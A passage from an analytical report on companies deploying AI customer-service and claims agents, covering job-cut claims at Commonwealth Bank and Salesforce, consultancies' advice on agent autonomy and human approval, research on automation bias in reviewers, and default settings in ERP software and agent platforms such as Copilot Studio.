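OpenAI supplied the technology, but none of these accounts shows that a claim by OpenAI or a consultancy led Klarna to adopt it. Leggett suspected that Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, wanted to appeal to investors by lowering its costs. It went public in September 2025.

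### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. A spokesman told Cyber Daily that the bot answered simple queries so that staff could concentrate on complex ones. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

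Even if that was right, it was a weak justification for cutting 45 jobs. The bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff and later reported about 50,000 phone calls a day, which is 250,000 to 350,000 a week depending on how busy weekends are. That is 104 to 146 calls a week per employee, so 2,000 calls are the weekly work of about 14 to 19 people. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates and some of the 45 may have done other work.

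The bank's staff also said calls weren't falling. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then withdrew the cuts, apologised, and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy.

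The Market Online reports the rise in calls as a fact, but the bank's statement didn't confirm it. A rise wouldn't prove that the bot had failed, since calls might have increased even more without it. Before cutting jobs, the bank needed to know how many calls were left for people to answer, which the employees on the phones could have told it.

By July 2026 the bank had a much larger system. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a platform that handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. A central agent works out what the customer wants and routes the request. A bot answers simple questions, while fraud disputes follow a fixed process. If the customer's words suggest vulnerability, a human specialist takes over, with an AI assistant that summarises the conversation and suggests replies. This division of work is sensible,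 but it makes the central agent's first decision a safeguard, because a vulnerable customer whom the agent fails to recognise may never reach the specialist.

The bank told Tarre that customers resolved 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions within the messaging channel in May. That figure excludes phone calls, which were the subject of the 2025 dispute, and doesn't measure savings. Tarre's report gives no figure for money or jobs saved.

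Microsoft's influence on the platform is well documented. The bank's engineers spent several weeks with Microsoft's teams near Seattle, Microsoft's engineers then worked in Sydney, and the bank moved nearly 700 chatbot topics into Microsoft's software. The bank also sought to influence Microsoft. Martin Lindsay, the executive in charge, said that the bank wanted to "shape their products". None of this shows that Microsoft's claims led to the 45 job cuts a year earlier, or even that the voice bot was part of the joint project. The bank said that it had misjudged how many staff it needed.

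### Salesforce's own support staff

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, began using its AI agent product, Agentforce, on its own help site in early 2025. Later that year its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, as TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* reported. He gave no dollar figure for the saving. By then Agentforce had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, roughly as many as people had.

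The company's written statements are milder. Salesforce told TechRadar that it was receiving fewer support cases and no longer needed to "actively backfill" support jobs, meaning replace people who left. In 2026, it said that it had moved hundreds of support engineers into growing parts of the business. Those transfers account for only a small part of a reduction of 4,000, so most of it must have come from people who left the company, for whatever reason, or from a change in how Salesforce counts support staff. A company that relies on resignations to copy the result has to wait for the savings and can't choose which experienced people it loses.

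Salesforce later reported that Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations and was resolving 63% of questions, with customers about as satisfied as they were with human staff. The remaining 37% would be about 960,000 conversations. People still handle the cases the agent can't, and Benioff described software in a supervisor role, helping agents and staff work together.

Here a vendor's belief in its product clearly did shape the decision, because the vendor is also the customer. In ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, Benioff calls Salesforce "customer zero" for Agentforce. The deployment may have saved a lot of money, but Salesforce had a reason to go ahead either way, since every job it could report as unnecessary helped to sell the product. An insurer doesn't earn money by selling its claims agent.

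Salesforce has since invested more in customer service, agreeing in June 2026 to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). It advertises Fin's agent as having "industry-leading resolution rates". An insurer comparing such rates needs to find out what counts as resolved, particularly if it will pay the vendor for each resolved case. A customer who gets a clear answer about a software setting probably has no reason to write again, but one whose spoiled-food claim the agent wrongly refuses may also stop writing, and the insurer could count that claim as resolved too.

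## What advisers recommend on autonomy and human oversight

The largest gains in McKinsey's hypothetical call centre came from agents that pay refunds without human approval. An insurer that wants similar savings has to decide which payments a person should still approve. The firms that publish savings estimates also advise on this decision, and much of their advice is more cautious than their estimates.

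McKinsey's *The agentic organization* describes the kind of company the firm thinks its clients should become, and its *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* is a guide for technology leaders. In *Trust in the age of agents*, McKinsey partner Rich Isenberg discusses how to keep agents under control. Deloitte's 2026 human capital report covers the subject in a chapter on decision-making. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) presents research by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, which also sponsored it. Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* is for customers assessing their own readiness.

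| Adviser | Which actions need a person | What allows autonomy to rise | Who is accountable | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | High-impact decisions | Monitoring that shows predictable behaviour | A clear owner for each agent | Its own client projects |
| Deloitte | Irreversible, ambiguous or critical decisions | Low risk and a well-defined task | Whoever makes the decision, with power to override the AI | A survey of more than 9,000 leaders, interviews and outside research |
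| Ransbotham and colleagues | Higher-risk uses | Regular negotiation between IT, HR and business units | Left partly open | A survey of 2,102 people and 11 interviews |
| Microsoft | Whatever the company's own guardrails specify | Progress in five separate capabilities | Owners whom the company appoints | Companies' reports about themselves |

### Which actions need approval

The consultancies agree that people should concentrate on high-stakes decisions, but they give little guidance on which decisions count as high-stakes. Deloitte borrows Amazon's distinction between one-way doors, which are decisions that are hard to reverse, and two-way doors, which are easy to reverse. Our insurer's agent could ask a customer for a clearer photo of the spoiled food without approval, because a needless request does little harm. A payment is harder to recover, so a handler should approve it. Refusals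 are harder to classify because the insurer can reverse one at any time, but only if it learns of the mistake, and some customers never complain.

McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* gives the example of a company that resolves legal disputes outside court. Agents accurately identified the main claims and sums of money, but lawyers still checked and approved these because the whole case depended on them. Agents also recommended a plan of work, which lawyers could change, and a person had to sign the document at the end.

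The claims agent in McKinsey's *The symbiotic enterprise* has more freedom. It makes refunds or goodwill payments "within preapproved thresholds", and how it passes a claim on depends on the claim's value, the product and how long the customer has been with the company. A person approves the rule in advance but not each payment. McKinsey doesn't suggest any thresholds, so the insurer still has to decide whether the limit should be, say, A$500 or A$5,000.

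The advisers also use different terms for human involvement. McKinsey puts people "above the loop", where they set policies, look into unusual results and adjust how closely people are involved. Someone above the loop may never see a particular payment, so this arrangement can provide less oversight than having a human on the loop, who watches the agent work. Deloitte uses "on the loop" for people who oversee results, but "in the loop" for people and AI "passing work back and forth", which needn't include approval. An executive whom Ransbotham and colleagues interviewed used "human-out-of-the-loop" for some low-risk uses. If two consultants both recommend a human in the loop, the insurer should ask each of them who can stop a payment before it goes out.

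### When an agent may do more

Isenberg advises technology leaders to make their teams prove that an agent has earned its autonomy and not to grant it "just because agents can do it". In *Agentic AI*, a Deloitte-sponsored white paper from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, Anil Vijayan of the research firm Everest Group describes a transition in which people first review every decision, then check a sample as their confidence grows, and eventually step in only when something goes wrong. Vijayan would begin with high-volume tasks where mistakes have minor consequences.

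The difficult part is deciding how much confidence is enough. Suppose our insurer's handlers review 300 of the agent's payments, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But with 1,200 payments a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 12 bad ones daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, handlers would need to review about 3,000 payments and find no mistakes.

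This calculation assumes that the handlers notice every mistake. If they miss half, 300 clean reviews only show that the error rate is probably below 2%. The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. Chevron's chief data and analytics officer told Ransbotham and colleagues that model updates arrive "every couple of months", so an insurer can't be sure that one version's record applies to the next.

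A good procedure would therefore also reduce an agent's autonomy when the evidence gets worse or becomes outdated. Some of the advice allows for this. Microsoft tells customers to reassess themselves in light of incidents, and Deloitte praises the software company Atlassian for regularly revisiting which decisions AI should make. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), another consultancy, recommends tracking how often people intervene. That is useful, but a low rate could mean either that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that nobody is looking closely.

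### Who answers for a mistake

Isenberg calls agency "a transfer of decision rights" and wants every agent to have an owner who is accountable for its performance. He wants boards to request a full list of agents and their owners, and to ask whether the company can reconstruct each decision from start to finish. He also wants them to ask how autonomy varies with risk, whether each agent has a verified identity and only the access it needs, and whether there is a plan for reversing its actions. These questions are more useful than asking whether there is a human in the loop, because vague answers to them are easier to spot.

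Ransbotham and colleagues are less definite. They write that leading companies are building governance that can handle "permanent ambiguity about who or what is responsible for making decisions". That may describe those companies accurately, but it is poor guidance for an insurer, because a regulator or an angry customer will want the name of the person responsible.

Naming an owner isn't enough either, because several people influence a bad payment. At our insurer, one manager owns the agent, another sets the payment limit, and a handler approves the payment. Deloitte recommends that the people who make decisions understand them and have real influence over them. It quotes a leader at the insurer Liberty Mutual, where claims adjusters can override the AI's suggestions, as saying that the real question is "Who gets to disagree with it, and how fast?" A handler with a queue to clear may not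 have time to disagree, even if allowed to.

### The evidence behind the advice

McKinsey relies mainly on its own work. *One year of agentic AI* draws on more than 50 projects that the firm led and dozens of others. This is relevant experience, but McKinsey chose the examples and had a commercial interest in the projects.

In McKinsey's experience, two to five people are enough to oversee 50 to 100 agents that run a whole process, such as taking on a new customer, which works out to between 10 and 50 agents per person. McKinsey doesn't report how many mistakes those people caught or missed. Isenberg warns that a company can't monitor agents "with a team of four people doing targeted assessments", because agents work too fast and never stop. He recommends using similar technology to monitor them.

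The two statements are compatible if other agents do most of the checking. *The agentic organization* describes critic agents that challenge outputs and guardrail agents that enforce policies. But the people in charge then depend on those agents being right. McKinsey's security guide explains how an error can spread between agents. One agent mistakes a loan applicant's short-term debt for income, a second calculates too high a credit score, and a third approves the loan. A checking agent that used the same wrong figure could also approve the loan.

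The survey by Ransbotham and colleagues shows what people expect, which is weaker evidence about what works. Only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, while 35% expected them to have it in three years, so the share that agrees would grow by 250%. Ransbotham and colleagues restate this in their recommendations as "250% growth is expected in AI decision-making authority", but the survey didn't measure how much authority agents have. Their advice to build central controls before deploying autonomous agents is sensible regardless of that figure.

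Microsoft's maturity model aligns with its own *Agent Readiness Framework*, and Microsoft acknowledges that the survey findings on readiness are self-reported by companies. Deloitte makes more use of outside research, citing a warning from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, against assuming that a human in the loop ensures safety. None of these publications compares companies that followed the advice with similar companies that didn't.

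### Does more autonomy mean more maturity?

*Building Enterprise-Ready AI* (2025), from the accounting and advisory firm Forvis Mazars, presents a maturity model whose fifth and highest level is "Full Autonomy". At that level, AI works in "complex, unpredictable scenarios with very limited, or without, human intervention". The firm calls levels four and five "more aspirational than realistic currently", but that still makes full autonomy a goal.

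Microsoft's promotional writing also presents greater autonomy as a sign of maturity. *The agentic future* describes agents that complete whole business processes with "fully autonomous actions" and calls this an "advanced stage of agentic maturity". *Becoming a Frontier Firm* refers to "escalating levels of agentic maturity and complexity", from a person helped by an assistant to people leading teams of agents that do core work "with relative autonomy".

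Microsoft is more careful in its maturity model for customers. Companies rate five capabilities separately, from level 100 to level 500, and Microsoft tells them not to combine the ratings into a single score. It expects uneven results and warns that a weak area may cause trouble as use grows. Higher levels involve better controls. According to Microsoft's *Pillar 5*, a company at level 200 has unclear decision rights and should define roles, owners and routes for escalating problems.

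Even so, one stated purpose of the model is to guide "safe progression toward more advanced and autonomous AI agents". Suppose an insurer tests its claims agent thoroughly, finds that it overlooks forged receipts, and decides that handlers will approve every payment indefinitely. That is a mature decision, but the insurer has made no progress toward more autonomous agents. It might still get credit under Microsoft's readiness framework, because the framework measures a company's ability to deploy agents "relative to enterprise objectives", and the insurer's objectives may be modest.

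McKinsey's *The symbiotic enterprise* warns against both "incrementalism", or making small improvements to an old way of working, and "overreach", or deploying autonomous systems faster than a company can govern them. But it also associates having people "in the loop" at every critical step with incremental gains, and McKinsey's *The agentic organization* urges companies to move "as quickly as possible toward the new agentic paradigm". McKinsey's caution is mostly about pace and controls. Accenture called its Technology Vision for 2025 *AI: A Declaration of Autonomy* and used the subtitle to ask whether trust is the limit of AI's "limitless possibilities".

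Other advice fits autonomy to the situation instead of ranking it this way. Deloitte recommends setting it according to the risk of each decision and the outcome the company wants. Ransbotham and colleagues describe Truist Bank using systems with and without a human in the loop, depending on the risk. *Machines That Manage Themselves*, BCG's short version of their report, recommends decision rights "tailored by workflow". A company that followed this advice could keep one agent under close supervision for years without falling behind.

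A single scale of levels is a problem because it combines how much an agent may do with how well the company controls it. At one insurer, the agent might pay up to A$5,000 without approval and keep no useful log. At another, handlers might approve every payment, have the full record and have practised stopping the agent. The first insurer's agent has more autonomy, but the second insurer has better control. A director who hears only that the second insurer is at "level two of five" will probably ask how to reach level three.

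### Frameworks from researchers and governments

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), at the University of Washington, also propose five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, but they define each by the role left to the user. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

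| User's role | What the agent does | In our insurer's claims team |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when the user asks | A handler runs the claim and asks the agent to find a policy clause |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | The handler and the agent each do part of the assessment |
| Consultant | Takes the lead and asks for the user's views | The agent runs the claim and asks the handler whether the list of food looks plausible |
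| Approver | Works alone until it needs approval or gets stuck | The agent prepares the payment and the handler approves it |
| Observer | Works alone while the user watches and can stop it | The agent pays and the handler monitors the payments |

Allianz's Project Nemo would probably belong in the fourth row, the second-highest level of autonomy, because a person is involved only at the end, to decide on each payout. A company that keeps final approval may still have given up more control over the earlier steps than its board realises.

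Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for agentic AI acknowledges that human approval can fail. Besides checkpoints for irreversible actions, it recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and auditing whether human oversight remains effective. Such audits are valuable because a company could otherwise keep an approval step for years without learning whether it ever stops a mistake.

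Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The Act separately requires organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

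Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims for spoiled food, so a European insurer's small-claims agent would probably fall outside it. McKinsey's security guide cites an older rule, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. That rule may matter more when an agent refuses a large claim.

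Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, such as life insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

### What a reviewer can do in 24 seconds

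Suppose our insurer's agents send 1,200 payments a day to one handler for approval. Working eight hours without a break, the handler has 24 seconds for each payment. That is enough to read a short summary, but not to open the policy, study the photos and look for an earlier claim for the same fridge. If a proper check takes four minutes, the insurer needs ten handlers.

McKinsey expects the amount of oversight people can provide to limit how many agents companies use. Its *You can't lead AI from the sidelines* describes a "burden of discernment" on managers, who will see more work, arriving faster and varying more in quality.

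More time would help but wouldn't solve the problem entirely, because people are bad at finding things that rarely occur. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A good claims agent rarely makes mistakes, so as it improves, its handlers may become worse at catching those that remain.

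A machine's suggestion can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct, but for 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

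Training, a common remedy, may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The doctors received advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those whose advice didn't contain these errors. These are medical tasks, and the researchers planted more errors than a good system would make, so an insurer can't use the results to estimate how many bad payments its handlers would miss. But the trial does suggest that bad AI advice can mislead even experts who have taken a course on AI.

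One of McKinsey's success stories is a property and casualty insurer that built a screen where reviewers could click on a statement in an AI-written summary to see the highlighted passage in the original document. This is a good design, and it would address the worry that a Nemo handler sees only another agent's summary. McKinsey reports "user acceptance levels near 95 percent". But acceptance doesn't measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, since people who accepted everything without reading it would produce an even higher figure. The insurer could test this by planting a few false summaries, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners.

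In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then letting the public review the case. An insurer's board could ask for the same evidence before it accepts "a handler approves every payment" as a safeguard.

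If the safeguard fails, the handler may get the blame. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a light on the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed. The lawyer who signs at the end of McKinsey's dispute workflow takes responsibility for the result as a licensed professional. That is fair if the lawyer has time to check the work and the power to send it back, but a handler with 24 seconds effectively has neither.

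### Reviewing less and choosing what to review

Advisers say people shouldn't try to review everything. McKinsey wants "enough oversight to manage risk without pulling agents back to human speed", with people investigating outliers instead of checking each line. Deloitte recommends setting risk thresholds that trigger a review and logging every disagreement between people and AI. Vendors also use this argument. meshIQ, which sells software for connecting and monitoring systems, cites McKinsey's research in *McKinsey Says Agentic Enterprises Need Automated Guardrails* when it warns of a "manual review bottleneck".

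Users of at least one agent seem to stop approving every step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions in advance to watching and intervening when needed.

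That is plausible, and the data are some of the best evidence that people can give an agent more freedom without ignoring it. But Anthropic sells the agent, and people who stay for 750 sessions probably trusted it more from the start. The data also don't show how many harmful actions either group missed. Programmers can usually test code and undo a change before it reaches customers, whereas an insurer can't easily undo 4,000 payments.

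Experiments give the advisers more direct support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This supports reserving people's attention for cases they judge better than the agent does.

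Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a way to select such cases in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system learned from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to defer to a clinician. On old British breast-screening records with known outcomes, it reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers than the usual two readers. An insurer could run a similar test on its past claims, but it would have fewer reliable outcomes to learn from, because it may never discover that a customer's freezer was empty.

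Selective review can catch only the mistakes in the cases selected. Suppose that 12 of our insurer's 1,200 daily payments are wrong. One handler could check all of them for 24 seconds each, or a tenth of them for four minutes each. Suppose also that the handler catches 30% of the mistakes in payments checked quickly and 90% in those checked slowly.

| What the handler reviews | Mistakes among the reviewed payments | Mistakes caught |
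|---|---|---|
| All 1,200, for 24 seconds each | 12 | 3.6 |
| 120 chosen at random, for four minutes each | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 120 that the system flags, containing 60% of the mistakes, for four minutes each | 7.2 | 6.5 |

Reviewing a random tenth of payments catches fewer mistakes than quickly reviewing all of them. Selective review does better only if the flagged tenth contains more than a third of the mistakes. Advisers who recommend selective review should therefore be able to show a client what share of past mistakes their thresholds would have flagged.

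How well human review works depends heavily on who flags the cases. In McKinsey's redesigned call centre, people step in when agents detect uncertainty or an unusual case, so they never see a mistake that the agent classifies as routine. Our insurer could use flags that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a second claim from the same address. It could also set aside 20 of the 120 daily reviews for payments chosen at random. These reviews would catch few mistakes, but after several weeks the insurer could use them to estimate how many the flags miss. It would still need a daily spending cap for faults that spread faster than anyone can review.

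If handlers review only the unusual claims, new staff may also see too few ordinary ones to recognise what is unusual. *The symbiotic enterprise* warns that automating junior work could leave companies short of experienced people "capable of governing autonomous systems". An insurer could have trainees process some routine claims from start to finish without the agent, though this would reduce the savings from using it.

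## How software templates and default settings carry advice into practice

An insurer that accepts all of this advice still has to enter it into software that comes with many settings already filled in. A default setting is what a program does until someone changes it. A template supplies a whole process, such as the steps for approving an expense claim. Both reflect somebody's opinion of how a company should work, and a busy project team can adopt that opinion without discussing it. Researchers have studied this most closely in enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems.

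### How ERP vendors built in "best practice"

ERP products came with ready-made processes for jobs like paying a supplier or closing the month's accounts, which vendors advertised as industry best practice. Buyers could choose among the vendor's options or pay programmers to change the code. Changed code is expensive to maintain because programmers have to check it, and often rewrite it, whenever the vendor releases a new version. For example, a change that cost A$300,000 to write and A$60,000 at each yearly upgrade would cost A$900,000 over ten years.

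Systems integrators therefore had a sound reason to tell clients to change their procedures rather than the software, and they also stood to benefit from that advice. In *Exposing Best Practices Through Narrative*, Wagner, Galliers and Scott cite earlier research in which consultants and vendors promoted best practices to gain economies of scale.

*The creation of 'best practice' software* (Wagner, Scott and Galliers, 2006) describes an ERP system for universities as the outcome of a social and political process, rather than of comparing several practices and picking the one that worked best. A leading American university (given the pseudonym Ivy) was designing the system with a software company (Vision), which planned to sell the result internationally. The researchers held 137 interviews with 53 people between June 1999 and August 2000.

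The main dispute was about research grants. Professors and their staff tracked commitments, the money a project has promised to spend but hasn't yet paid out. Ivy's budget director, who had once run a business, thought the university's methods were primitive and wanted time-phased budgeting, in which managers plan spending period by period. The director had influence with the vice president for finance, and the project team designed the system around this method without consulting the professors. Vision sold the method as best practice for universities, although one of the professors' advocates said they knew of no university that used it the way the new system did.

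Ivy's own staff never fully accepted the system. Administrators went on keeping grant records in Excel, and a former provost, an economics professor, couldn't read his grant report. The project team had to add software that turned the system's data back into commitments. It also opened two support centres, where clerks entered figures for people who kept their old methods. The university had expected to close the centres soon, but they were still open more than three years after the installation. Ivy continued to praise the product in public. The university depended on Vision for upgrades and, according to Wagner and colleagues, feared that low sales would reduce Vision's investment.

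This is one project, and the interviews record how people saw the dispute, not what it cost. Still, it shows that a "best practice" can be little more than one customer's preference. The practice built into the software was what one university's budget director preferred, and an integrator that told a second university to adapt to it would have been passing on advice that hadn't worked at the first. An insurer that is offered a "best practice" template for AI claims agents could ask which insurers use it and whether their claims handlers still keep separate spreadsheets.

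### What clients learned and what they gained

Clients expected consultants to pass on some of their knowledge. Ko, Kirsch and King (2005) surveyed matched pairs of consultants and client staff from 96 ERP projects for *Antecedents of Knowledge Transfer from Consultants to Clients in Enterprise System Implementations*. They counted knowledge as transferred only if the client could apply it. Clients learned more when they already knew enough to absorb the lessons, when they and the consultant understood the project in the same way, and when both were interested in the work itself. A strained relationship between them hindered learning.

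This fits Attewell's view that outside help lowers knowledge barriers, although the learning isn't automatic. The study was also about the skills needed to install and run a system. Staff could learn all of those without knowing why a process is set up the way it is, or who would be worse off under a different one.

Standard processes may still have been worth adopting. In *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) compared companies that had bought ERP software from the German firm SAP with companies that hadn't. The buyers did better on a wide range of financial measures and the stock market valued them more highly, though their performance slowed shortly after installation. However, better-run companies may have been more likely to buy the software, and the study had few years of data after installation. The comparison also doesn't show whether the built-in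 practices produced the gains, which could have come from just having all of a company's records in one place.

The supermarket chain Lidl is the standard example of a client that rejected a practice built into software. In 2011 it began replacing its stock management system with SAP's retail software, with help from the consultancy KPS. It gave up in July 2018 after spending about €500 million, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt. SAP's software valued stock at the price customers pay, while Lidl used the price it had paid itself. Lidl didn't want to change its method, so the software had to be modified.

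Lidl chose an exception to the standard that SAP had chosen. KPS helped to implement the exception, and Lidl's management, which changed several times during the project, kept paying until it cancelled the work. The press accounts don't show whether KPS argued against the exception, so it is hard to say how much KPS was to blame for the failure. The case also doesn't prove that Lidl should have accepted the standard, since Ivy helped to write its own standard and still had to pay for extra software and two support centres.

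### Setting up a claims agent in Copilot Studio

Platforms for building AI agents come with fewer ready-made business processes than ERP software did. A company describes the agent's job in ordinary language and connects it to the company's own systems. Much of the vendor's advice is therefore in the default settings.

Defaults can strongly influence what people do even when they are easy to change. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar staff who had to sign up, and most of the new members kept the default savings rate. Nobody has run a similar test on companies that configure AI agents. A company with a security team probably examines its settings more closely than an employee reads a pension form, but many companies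 have no such team.

Suppose our insurer builds its agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft, by default users have to sign in with a Microsoft account, the agent isn't shared with anyone, and it reaches other systems with the credentials of the person using it. An employee who can't open the payroll therefore can't reach it through the agent either. If the maker turns off sign-in, supplies shared credentials or opens the agent to the whole company, an automatic scan gives a warning before publication.

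These defaults suit an agent that only staff use. Our insurer's customers have no staff accounts and no right to open its policy records. An agent that deals with them directly will probably need a different way to check who they are, and credentials from the insurer to open the records. The insurer would have good reasons for both changes, but they would remove most of the built-in protection before the agent handled any claims. Microsoft (2026) lists agents without authentication and agents open to an entire organization among the risky configurations to look for.

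Next the insurer adds a tool that pays claims. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the agent may by default use the tool at any time, based on what the user writes, and doesn't ask the user to confirm. It also fills in the tool's inputs from the conversation, so if a customer writes that A$480 worth of food has spoiled, the agent could take 480 as the amount to pay. The maker can instead set an input to a fixed value or a formula. Microsoft recommends asking for confirmation in sensitive or regulated fields, and when the agent makes changes on the user's behalf.

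In this case, though, the user is the customer, and asking claimants to confirm a payment doesn't establish whether the insurer owes it. To involve a claims handler, the insurer has to build a separate approval step.

Some of Microsoft's templates lean towards caution. In one Microsoft training exercise, the learner builds an agent for expense claims. An employee uploads a receipt, an AI stage assesses the claim using a policy document, and the process includes routing rules and approval by a manager. An insurer that started from this exercise would have a person in its process from the beginning. But Microsoft's announcement of "AI approvals", in which the AI makes the decision, refers to "any human approval stages you include", so a customer can also leave them out.

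A newer option, set separately for each tool, makes the agent wait for a person to review an action. Microsoft (2026) scheduled it for general release in September and gave payments as an example. The option works independently of the agent's instructions, so a customer shouldn't be able to talk the agent out of it, but the maker still has to turn it on. The reviewer can approve an action, refuse it, or approve it for the session. A reviewer who approves payments for the session would presumably not see later ones in that session. For agents that operate a computer screen, Microsoft emails review requests with a time limit, so the insurer would also need a rule for requests that nobody answers.

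Microsoft gives administrators audit logs and alerts about agents' activity. Administrators can also stop everyone in the company from publishing agents that use generative AI, which would keep new agents from going live but may not stop one that is already paying claims. According to the AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry, the user can pause or stop an agent at any time, but that user may be the claimant.

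The table adds a question about access to the five decisions from the start of the report.

| Decision | What the insurer inherits | What the insurer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the agent? | People who sign in and with whom the maker has shared it | How customers prove who they are |
| Which actions may it take? | Any tool the maker adds, at any time | Whether to add a payment tool, and what must happen before it runs |
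| Up to what sum? | No payment limit | A limit per claim and a daily total, built into the payment workflow |
| Who approves? | Nobody | A handler, through an approval stage or the switch for that tool |
| What does the system log? | Audit logs for administrators | Whether handlers can see the documents and reasons behind each payment |
| Who can stop it? | The user, during a conversation | A way for any handler to stop all payments |

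The insurer gets ready-made controls on access but has to supply nearly all of its controls on money. That is reasonable up to a point, because Microsoft can't know what a fridge full of food is worth. But the A$500 limit then depends on whoever configures the payment workflow, quite possibly an integrator's employee, and there will be no limit if nobody raises the question.

### Defaults on other platforms

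Vendors can choose different defaults from Microsoft's. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent on its Breeze platform, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. But a HubSpot agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. A small-claims agent that starts whenever a customer files a form would be an example.

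Staufer and colleagues use the five levels of autonomy that Feng, McDonald and Zhang defined by the user's role. They found that on business platforms, people control nearly everything while designing an agent, but the agent often operates at the three highest levels once it is running. On six platforms, including Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit, an event such as a new email can start a task that runs without human involvement.

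Salesforce's Agentforce distinguishes between public and private actions, and Salesforce advises verifying a customer's identity before allowing private ones. The AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry notes that agents can ask for approval, but the only emergency stop it lists is the user's ability to refuse an action, which can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. Salesforce advises businesses to let routine decisions "flow autonomously" and send high-stakes ones to a person, and it calls the threshold a "strategic design choice". Like the consultancies' advice, this leaves the insurer to set the sum above which a person decides.

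Semjonova, who writes for the trade site Salesforce Ben, reports that Salesforce is also switching Agentforce on by default for every customer with access to it, as part of its Winter '27 release. Companies will no longer have to decide whether they want agents before the product is switched on, a decision that might have led someone to ask about controls, though the change doesn't connect an agent to any company's payment system.

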